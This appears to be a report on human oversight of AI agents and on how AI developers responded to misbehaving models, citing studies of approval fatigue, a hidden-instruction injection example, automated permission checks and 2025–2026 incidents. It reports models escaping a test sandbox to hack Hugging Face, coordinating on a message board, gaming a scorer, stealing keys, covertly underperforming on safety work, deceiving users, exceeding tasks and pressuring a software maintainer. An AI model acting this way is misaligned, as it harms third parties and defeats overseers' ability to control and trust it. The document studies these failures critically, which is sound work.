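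Holstein and colleagues then tested whether paying for independent work would help. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs, with AI suggestions. Some participants received a bonus for every correct answer they worked out themselves. Others could earn one only when the AI was unsure, and a comparison group had no such bonus. Maximum earnings were the same in all three groups.

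The comparison group accepted the AI's answer without trying the problem 51% of the time, compared with 13% for the group offered the general bonus and 20% for the group offered the targeted one. Accuracy was nearly the same in all three, at 64.3% in the comparison group, 63.2% with the general bonus and 65.3% with the targeted bonus. Many people with the general bonus said they would solve a problem themselves and then entered the AI's answer to collect the money, so judging this bonus only by how often people declined the AI's help would make it look much more successful than it was.

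### Why people approve an agent's requests

AI agents often ask the user's permission before they delete a file, send a message or run a command, and frequent requests can lead to approval fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents gradually weakens the attention and skill it requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which developers treat users' approvals as a sign of success, and so train agents to produce plans that tired people will accept. Their position paper relies on earlier research and users' accounts, and they didn't measure approval fatigue or the feedback loop.

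Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, and the AI search company Perplexity both call approval fatigue a core vulnerability, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Anthropic has also published figures for its programming agent, Claude Code. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of permission requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are probably harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they read plans more closely, though they may also reject a safe plan because they would rather do the work another way. Many users avoid permission requests altogether, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off.

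Anthropic's best evidence comes from a study of 1,053 paid testers. In each session, the researchers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but they worked in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose, so the study provides little evidence of how they would behave if a mistake could ruin their company. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline comes from comparing different people, and those who got through 50 requests may just have been the fastest clickers. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it was using the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automated check.

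There is some evidence that people adjust their vigilance to the stakes. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study, how closely software practitioners watched AI agents depended on how risky the task felt, how much they trusted the agent, how tired they were and how much time they had.

Even an attentive user may be unable to stop an agent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) mentions a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her inbox anyway, and kept going when she told it to stop.

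### Two hundred requests a day

A reviewer who receives 200 requests a day handles 4,200 in a month of 21 working days. If one of them is harmful, approving every request would be right 99.98% of the time.

Suppose the reviewer performs like Anthropic's testers and refuses 17% of harmful requests among the first 50 each day and 5% of later ones. If a harmful request is equally likely to come at any point in the day, the reviewer catches about 8% of them. In a year of 50,000 requests, twelve of them harmful, the reviewer would catch roughly one, with a 37% chance of catching none. The reviewer may never hear about the other eleven unless someone traces the damage back to the approval. By comparison, the English experts who read mammograms each found about 40 cancers a year.

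Reading each request carefully would help, but it takes time. In an experiment reported in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), people using the most effective display typically took 33 seconds per request and refused 76% of the harmful ones. At that speed, our reviewer would spend about 39 hours reading requests for each harmful one that arrived.

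If the reviewer's time costs $100 an hour, reading every request is worthwhile when a harmful one would do more than about $5,000 of damage. A company facing a million-dollar loss should therefore want someone to read them all. But a reviewer who does all the reading and bears 1% of the loss would gain from it only if the damage exceeded about $500,000.

### Sending reviewers fewer requests

If people tire, asking them to check everything can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a mathematical model, not tests of human reviewers. In the example, a reviewer who sees only 50 requests a day and refuses 17% of the harmful ones will catch more than a reviewer who sees all 200, as long as those 50 include about half of the harmful requests.

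Yan's experiment shows that reducing the number of approval requests is not enough to improve oversight. She compared three permission systems with 113 people who supervised a simulated agent through 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. People who approved every action individually blocked 60% of those seven. A second group set standing rules in advance and saw an average of 10.9 requests, but the group and its rules together blocked 40%.

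The standing rules automatically allowed few unwanted actions. Participants usually told the agent to ask them first, then approved two-thirds of the unwanted actions when it did. The session was too short to show whether fewer requests prevent fatigue over a working day. Yan added some people to the standing-rules group after the initial random assignment. Some participants may also have really wanted the lounge pass.

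Another proposal is to save human review for actions that nobody can undo. This makes sense under the threshold rule, because missing a reversible mistake does less harm, but none of these studies tested it separately. The reviewer would also still have to recognize harm. In an example from Hossain and colleagues, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into the report. The agent then asks permission to send the report to the auditor, and both the recipient and the file name look fine.

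Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps people catch an AI agent's harmful actions. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. With an ordinary permission request, they approved 55% of the harmful actions. This fell to 32.5% when they also saw the user's original instructions and a full log of events, and to 24.2% when the display also explained the combined effect of the agent's steps. The second drop could be due to chance. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 8% to 14%. The volunteers became more cautious, but they also became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as measured by d′, which rose from about 1.3 to 1.8.

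The volunteers also saw far more harmful requests than a working reviewer would. A reviewer who refused 14% of harmless requests in the 200-a-day job would make about 600 mistaken refusals a month. The reviewer would probably become more willing to approve requests and then miss more harmful ones, as people do when they search for rare targets.

### Planted tests and automated checks

Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether reviewers catch them. If a reviewer misses one, the company could then offer a break or more training. One planted request a day would give our reviewer about 250 extra harmful examples a year, each with immediate feedback. Anthropic's study used a planted command to measure attention, but it didn't test whether regular planting improves attention. The evidence that it might comes from image searches, where planted targets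 reduced misses most reliably when they resembled the real ones.

People can also decide what they think before they see the AI's advice. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* reports that this helped trainee teachers in a randomized experiment. Doing this 200 times a day would be hard, but it could suit a few important decisions.

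Automated first review has stronger results. Anthropic's system uses an AI model to check risky actions before they run. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the tester study. In an earlier test on real actions, it blocked only 0.4% of ordinary ones but missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones. An employee had refused each of those 52 or someone had flagged it later, so the test left out dangerous actions that nobody noticed.

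With those error rates, the check would block about 17 harmless requests a month in our example, along with most of the harmful ones. If a person then reviewed only the blocked requests, about one in 20 would be harmful instead of one in 4,200. The reviewer would see harmful requests often enough to learn from them, but about two a year would get past the check and never reach the reviewer. (In Anthropic's system, the agent usually looks for another way to do the task after a block. The user has to take over approvals after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.)

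Having a person review everything the software allowed might add little protection. The automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of those. They would have caught about 16 if people and software had failed independently, so the two seem to have had trouble with the same commands.

Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to the live systems a business depends on. Its study didn't measure how well they would do this, because the testers were answering a stream of small requests. An engineer with an hour to examine one important change might do much better, particularly if a mistake would hurt their own company. None of these experiments tested that situation.

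## What OpenAI and Anthropic did when their models misbehaved

Staff who decide whether to release an AI model have more time than someone approving an agent's requests, and a bad decision can hurt their employer. In April 2025, OpenAI had to decide whether to release an update to its GPT-4o model. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. But some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off.

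### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI trusted the users' reactions over the testers' doubts and released the update. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong with the model, which flattered people, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Late that night OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

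OpenAI acted quickly, about two days after the rollout ended. But 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI did not have a clear warning. Staff had discussed the risk of flattery for some time, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for it, and nobody explicitly flagged it during the hands-on testing, where some testers were more worried about tone and style. The testers' position was a little like Roger Boisjoly's before the Challenger launch, because they had a bad feeling about the model while the quantitative evidence favored releasing it. But another week of testing would have done OpenAI very little harm, since users already had a working version.

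OpenAI later called the release "the wrong call." It promised to block future releases over problems with a model's behavior, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and user tests looked good. Until then, it had used its deception tests more to track progress than to block releases.

### Warnings before the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026 OpenAI used a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could hack. The test asks AI agents to find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it in a supposedly isolated environment and switched off some safeguards to see the models' full ability. Agents escaped, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

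The table follows the *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that OpenAI published in August.

| 2026 | What people noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board that agents had improvised, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission | Training continued, and the leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the board |
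| 27 June | A security tool detected suspicious activity on the internal network, and responders traced it to ExploitGym and a message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
| 5 July | A shared software service had crashed, and responders found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about and resumed testing on 7 July |
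| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that someone had broken in | The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its own data |
| 19 July | A security tool detected unusual use of internal accounts | Responders began stopping the test about five and a half hours later |

People at OpenAI noticed each of the company's own warnings but mishandled them in different ways. In May the people who saw the problem didn't get the news to those who needed it. In June the responders had the right facts but misjudged them. On 5 July OpenAI acted firmly, but it treated the incident as a fault in one piece of software and gave the agents a repaired version. The on-call staff seem to have decided themselves that the test could continue. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that a manager overruled someone who wanted to stop it.

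OpenAI missed the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening. The company had automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. They covered many training runs and most of the coding that agents did for employees. They did not cover these tests, even though the models had been told to hack and had fewer safeguards than usual.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI more or less agrees. It wrote in the technical report that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, and in a blog post published the same day, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), it wrote that they "should have" done so.

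The June decision is the most revealing because stopping the test would have been cheap. If stopping had cost OpenAI $500,000 in computing and delays, and a break-in like the one that followed cost $50 million, then under the threshold rule the responders should have stopped if they thought there was at least a 1% chance of a break-in. They already knew that agents meant to work alone were communicating and using a shared service to move around the network.

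One likely reason they let it continue is that agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things. Signs of hacking would look normal to someone who knew about the test, much as foam strikes looked normal to NASA's managers. But the message board, which the test didn't call for, should have made this alert stand out.

### What the outside investigators could check

OpenAI invited three outside researchers to study the agents' behavior: two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 records of individual agents' work for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seem to have been trying mainly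 to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, so that they could trick it into passing them on impossible tasks.

The investigators did not examine how OpenAI had responded, because their agreement excluded OpenAI's own investigation and its plans for fixing the problems. The account of who saw each alert, and what they decided, therefore comes from OpenAI alone. The review was also limited to a short period. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 7 and 13 July. Wijk and colleagues write that the agreed period began on 26 June, but almost all the records they reviewed date from 7 July or later.

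That account is easier to believe because it embarrasses OpenAI. But an outsider with access to the staff's messages might have found other warnings, or learned whether anyone argued for stopping the test on 27 June. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the investigators' report, although the investigators wrote that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they noted it. They also acknowledged that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

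### Five and a half hours on 19 July

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 p.m. UTC. By 2:43 p.m. agents were reading stored passwords and keys, 956 in all, including some belonging to OpenAI's security monitoring tool. By about 4 p.m. they had full control of a machine in OpenAI's cloud, and around 5 p.m. they took over part of the test itself. Responders began stopping the test at 5:37 p.m. According to an OpenAI statement quoted in *AI #195* (2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, five agents also changed evaluation settings that day and retrieved private grading code.

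Most of the damage OpenAI lists for that day therefore came after the alarm. OpenAI has since adopted a stricter rule for the most severe alerts from its chain-of-thought monitors. If the people on call can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. If they had followed this rule for the 19 July alert, they would have paused the test at about 12:33 p.m., more than two hours before agents read the stored keys.

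The rule also shifts the burden of proof, because an OpenAI responder now has to show that there is no real problem or else stop. Before Challenger's launch, Bob Lund thought he had to prove that the boosters would fail. OpenAI's rule is much closer to how the US Navy's SUBSAFE program treats submarines.

But the rule might not have helped on 27 June, because the responders had an explanation for that alert, and people who think they understand an alert may see no need to pause. The rule also works only if tests are technically easy to stop, and in August OpenAI was still building tools to halt a given kind of test across the whole company.

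OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but the comparison favors the current monitors, because OpenAI improved them after the incident to catch the kinds of behavior it then knew about. An earlier alert is also useful only if someone acts on it, and the alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in but did not prevent it.

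### What OpenAI shut down and what stayed on sale

The research model behind most of the attack was never meant for release, and only a small number of employees used it. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by 23 July. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. On 29 July, six days after the reported shutdown, it found one more version still running and shut that down too.

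OpenAI also paused certain training for two weeks, including some for Astra, its next major model, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). It held back some larger runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for longer, and restarted a large one on 28 August. Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security," according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggests that this may be the first public case of a leading AI company slowing work on a model specifically because of its hacking ability.

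Customers kept their access to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model in the attack. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the outside investigation, attributes roughly 5% of the activity to it. OpenAI had a reasonable argument for keeping it on sale, since models in later tests were over 100 times less likely to break into computer systems when they ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. But OpenAI also earned money from GPT-5.6 Sol, while the model it shut down had no customers. Both caution and self-interest would have led to these decisions, so they are weak evidence of which mattered more.

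OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra in early September, although it was the first model the company had rated as critical in hacking ability. In tests, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, took that chance in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model to date," meaning the one most likely to do what people intended.

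### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and went beyond what users had asked without checking with them. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) adds that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within its authorized task and one of whether it accurately reported what it had done.

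In this case OpenAI found the problem in its own tests and acted on it before any customer used the model. It isn't clear how long the decision took. OpenAI made the announcement only after the Wall Street Journal had reported the cancellation that day.

OpenAI gave up a valuable model when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, writes that people expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. That independence may have contributed to the misbehavior, since a model that works longer without asking anyone has more chances to exceed its instructions. OpenAI lost less than it might have, though, because GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for only a few weeks and two more new models had come out the week before.

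Employees may have kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after OpenAI cancelled its release. A model can do harm without being released, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, the company had recently begun to require an alignment test before employees could use Astra or similar models, and to monitor everything those models did. If GPT-6.1 Astra failed that test, employees should have lost access to it. But a company may reasonably set a lower standard for its own researchers, who have to run a misbehaving model to find out what went wrong.

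The only direct hint is weak. Davis (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra After Safety Tests Find Deception*, a brief online summary of the Journal's report, says that OpenAI would use the same base model for further research. A base model is a model before the later training that shapes much of its behavior. So OpenAI apparently cancelled the product but kept the base model, the most expensive part of it.

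GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, about a month after the planned date for GPT-6.1. OpenAI had said it would investigate the failures and strengthen its monitoring and guardrails, and it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It is unclear whether training made the new model more honest or only better at passing the two evaluations that its predecessor failed. To find out, OpenAI would need tests that played no part in the training, and preferably evidence from ordinary use.

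### A model that quietly did worse work

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions described the work as safety research, and about 16% when they described it as research on making models more capable. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

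OpenAI's automated monitors mostly missed this, so the first warning came from employees who thought something was odd about the work. The employees deserve some credit, because the difference is very hard to see in any one result. The model failed 84% of the items even when it showed no sign of holding back, so a failure is only about 7% more likely on a safety task than on an ordinary one (90% versus 84%). If the items were independent, a researcher would need nearly 500 of each kind of task to have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual significance level.

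Reading individual results more vigilantly would hardly help with this. The researcher needs a controlled comparison, and someone has to suspect a problem before running one.

The model's behavior may have had a partly defensible cause. The drop coincided with ethical doubts in the model's reasoning, and some of the tasks involved work such as teaching other models to evade monitors. OpenAI wrote that an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of these cases. But the model hid its reluctance, so the researchers could have mistaken deliberately poor work for evidence that an idea had failed. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause, which makes it harder to know what to retrain.

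GPT-6 Astra had been on sale for about two months when OpenAI published the finding, and the company does not seem to have withdrawn it. Perhaps it saw no need, because most customers don't use the model for safety research. But the finding affects OpenAI's own safety work more than its customers, since the company relies on such research to make later models safe.

### Claude Mythos 5 and a real software project

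In Anthropic's case, outsiders found the problem. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without its usual safeguards against hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person who maintained it. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) that no harm resulted.

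The institute then replayed the scenario with changes, but telling the model that its target was a real person unconnected to the test did not reduce the rate of attacks. Yet when researchers asked the model separately about such an attack, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. A company that only asked its model questions about right and wrong would have missed the danger.

Anthropic's report, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), calls the behavior "a severe form of dishonesty." Both reports came out in October, about three months after the test. It is unclear whether Anthropic restricted access to Mythos 5 in the meantime. Public criticism of a model's behavior does a company some harm, but customers can keep using the model.

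Anthropic did produce a better-behaved successor. In tests where the barriers around the model were deliberately weak, Mythos 5 used passwords or files from outside its permitted area in 39% of scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). This suggests that a company can fix such a problem without giving up the product. But the UK institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that in 96% of cases an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was in an alignment test. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than it would in real use.

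Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said their own models had hacked real systems during testing before release.

### What each kind of stopping costs

Companies have several ways to stop a model, and some are much cheaper than others.

| Kind of stopping | Example | What the company gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a test | ExploitGym, July 2026 | Some results and computing time |
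| Withdrawing an update | GPT-4o, April 2025 | A few improvements, since the previous version took over |
| Ending internal use | The research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack | A tool that a small number of employees used |
| Pausing training | Two weeks for some models and longer for some large runs | Progress on later models |
| Cancelling a release | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | At least a month of sales of a better model |

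Retraining is harder to classify. It takes staff time and computing power and delays the model, but the company still ends up with something to sell, which makes retraining attractive even when nobody knows what caused the problem. It can also do harm if the new training only teaches the model to hide the behavior.

Ending internal use disrupted little work in July because so few people used the research model. Doing the same with a model that writes much of a company's code could severely slow every research project. Customers wouldn't notice, so the company would get less public credit for it than for cancelling a release.

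Cost doesn't fully explain these decisions. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff declined to stop a test, although stopping a test costs less than any other measure on the list. A month later, when both the company and the public knew about the break-in, OpenAI paused the training of its most important models. The problem in June was mostly poor judgment, which a larger budget for pauses would not have fixed.

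In all the examples in the table, the company also had a fallback. Suppose a new model would bring in 5% more revenue than the one already on sale. Holding it back for two months would cost the company about three days' revenue, while withdrawing its only good model for two months would cost 20 times as much. Under the threshold rule, a company that would hold back the new model over a 1% chance of disaster would not withdraw its only good model until the chance reached about 17%. OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore weak evidence about what it would do with a dangerous model it could not easily replace.

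### Did OpenAI shelve GPT-6.1 Astra because people were watching?

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra ten weeks after publicly disclosing the Hugging Face attack. According to Axios, Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed the company in August, and other states had asked it to preserve documents. In those circumstances, releasing a model that had just scored worse on deception and on staying within its authorized task would have been reckless even for a company that cared only about its reputation and legal bills.

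California sued seven weeks after the decision, on 16 November, so the lawsuit can't have prompted it. But OpenAI's executives could probably see that a lawsuit like this was coming. The state alleges that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

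The suit may make AI companies take warnings more seriously, since ignoring one could now be expensive. It could also make them less open. OpenAI's published list of early warnings seems useful to anyone arguing that the attack was foreseeable, so other companies' lawyers might advise them to publish less. The missile crews at Malmstrom hid their mistakes for a similar reason.

OpenAI's decision can also be seen more favorably. The company treated the Hugging Face attack as an alarming near miss, calling it a "warning shot," and then changed its tests, monitoring and rules on when to stop. Its deception tests, which did little to block releases in 2025, helped to stop one in 2026. If the new rules last, it may not matter much that embarrassment helped to produce them. Airlines similarly became safer after public disasters, and their passengers benefited whatever the airlines' motives were.

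A cancellation that nobody had been pressing for would be better evidence that OpenAI uses its power to stop a model. Some may have happened without the public knowing, since a company doesn't have to announce a model it never releases. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra partly because a newspaper found out. Companies can also keep quiet about the doubts they override. OpenAI described its testers' unease about GPT-4o only after the release had gone wrong, and might never have mentioned that unease if users had liked the model's flattery.

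## Whether an AI developer would stop a valuable model

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more capable than its safety measures could handle. It dropped that promise in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, one executive said it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

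OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra was a fairly easy case, because the company already had a good model on sale. With only inconclusive signs of danger, a company would find it harder to stop a model that earned much of its revenue or did much of its research.

### What the companies have promised

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework that lists the dangerous abilities the company looks for in its models and the precautions it will take if it finds them. The table gives the main terms of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026).

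| Company | When it promises to hold back | How rivals affect the promise | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It will delay a "highly capable" model if the risk is not contained and it has a clear lead, or if its safeguards are worse than those of careful rivals | No firm promise in a close race with careless rivals | The chief executive and a designated safety officer, plus the board and a trust in some cases |
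| OpenAI | It will withhold a model rated High until safeguards are sufficient, and halt development of one rated Critical until it has specified adequate safeguards | It may relax its safeguards if a rival releases a similar model with weaker ones | The chief executive or a delegate |
| Google DeepMind | It will withhold a model from release until it judges the remaining risk acceptable | Rivals' weaker safeguards can make a release more acceptable | An unnamed "governance function" |

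Anthropic's firm promises apply only to highly capable models. A model counts as highly capable only if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. In other cases Anthropic says it would "strongly consider pausing." It argues that if one careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

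That argument has some force, since a pause by Anthropic would not make anyone else's model safer. But every developer can make the same argument about the others. Under Anthropic's own rules, if the company relies heavily on rivals' risks to justify going ahead, the risk report must be approved by both its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to protect the company's public mission.

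In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund call the February rewrite the policy's most significant update yet. Anthropic had already made smaller changes. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each new level of danger before its models reached that level, and in May 2025 it stopped requiring its main security standard to protect against sophisticated insiders.

People disagree about whether the 2026 rewrite broke a promise. Anthropic says it always meant the policy to change as it learned more, but a commenter in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* wrote that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Public commitments still have some value, because a company that backs out of one has to explain itself. But Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some outsiders now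 consider such commitments worthless, and Anthropic dropped this one when it only expected careless rivals to become a problem, a situation that its policy says "has not yet arisen."

OpenAI added its own clause about rivals in April 2025, and Fortune (2025) reported criticism of it. Before loosening its safeguards under the clause, OpenAI must confirm what the rival did, announce the change publicly, judge that the overall risk won't rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Its safeguards could still become almost as weak as those of its least careful competitor.

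OpenAI's promise to halt development was first tested in August 2026, when the company concluded that Astra might be Critical in hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported that a significant number of Astra's training and testing jobs were still on hold. Others continued because they met the company's new security requirements. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and released the model within days.

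The clause allows this, because it requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards. The safeguards were substantial. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored. But OpenAI wanted to release Astra, and it also wrote the standard and judged whether Astra met it.

Google DeepMind's framework doesn't commit the company to pausing training. Its safeguards against misuse apply only when a model is released to outside users. For models that could speed up AI research or evade oversight, it also requires safeguards for risky internal uses. Only its security requirements, which mainly guard against theft, apply to further development, and the company can meet them by matching the security of similar models elsewhere. The April 2026 revision added a lower warning level for models that can get around basic oversight.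 An article in the newsletter frontierrisk, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the revision an improvement but describes the section on governance as thin.

### Pausing together

A developer that fears losing ground might stop if its rivals stopped too. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed a way to arrange this:

1. Developers or outside testers check the most advanced models for dangerous abilities.
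2. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, holds back similar models and restricts access to any already in use.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and do the same with their own similar models.
4. The developers find out what went wrong and add precautions.
5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

The plan could rely on public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor that tests everyone's models, or a law. Alaga and Schuett think antitrust law is a serious obstacle, since rivals who agree to hold back products may look like a cartel. They also do not specify how dangerous a model must be to fail. They cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that developers should pause if they detect "sufficiently dangerous" capabilities, but those experts could still disagree about which models meet that description.

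OpenAI has moved toward this idea. In *People must remain in control of the future*, which the company published on 30 November 2026, its leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. But Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the proposal doesn't set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or specify consequences for a company that breaks the rules.

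On 29 September 2026, six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed voluntary commitments with President Trump called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start before they have standards to audit against. Because the accord is voluntary, an auditor's power to stop anything will probably depend on what each company agrees to.

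### The case that developers would keep going

Pessimists expect the evidence of danger to be ambiguous, delay to be expensive and rivals to carry on. They also expect developers to find an innocent explanation for each incident.

In a 2024 essay, *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagined a company whose AI already does most of its research. The company catches the AI making changes that would have given it control of the computers it runs on. Shlegeris would find this terrifying, but he doubted that it would persuade the company to withdraw the model. Others at the company could argue that models often do strange things, that this one might have been acting out a story from its training data, and that a competitor was only months behind.

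The Hugging Face break-in partly tested Shlegeris's prediction. OpenAI's agents did far more than attempt an escape, and the company shut down the research model behind most of the attack but kept selling the other model involved. The research model was also much less valuable than the one in the essay, so he could still be right about a company that depends on its AI for most of its work.

In the online resources for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that a warning helps only people who know what to do about it. An airline that finds a cracked fuel line can replace it, but a developer that catches a model lying may not know what caused the lie. The developer may be tempted to retrain the model until the tests look better, since the only alternative seems to be an indefinite pause.

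There is strong evidence that delay is costly. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security measures had brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that so many people were using Astra in September that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Withdrawing Astra then would have been very expensive. Delaying its successor might have cost less, since OpenAI already lacked enough computing power to serve its customers.

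Competition is a weaker excuse for not slowing down than AI companies suggest. According to Semafor, the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without help from regulators, but OpenAI slowed down alone in August. Constantin reports that it also paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost," after an agent escaped from the isolated environment where it was being trained. These pauses show that a leading company can stop for a few weeks, though it's much less clear that one could stop for a year.

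Developers may also get used to incidents. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (Willison, 2025) quotes an essay by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who applies Diane Vaughan's idea to companies that let AI systems take important actions without reliable safeguards. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so the companies relax, and some stop checking. Rehberger writes that they "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security." He is mainly concerned with outsiders who hide malicious instructions in text that a model reads, and he argues from examples, so his essay doesn't show how common the problem is.

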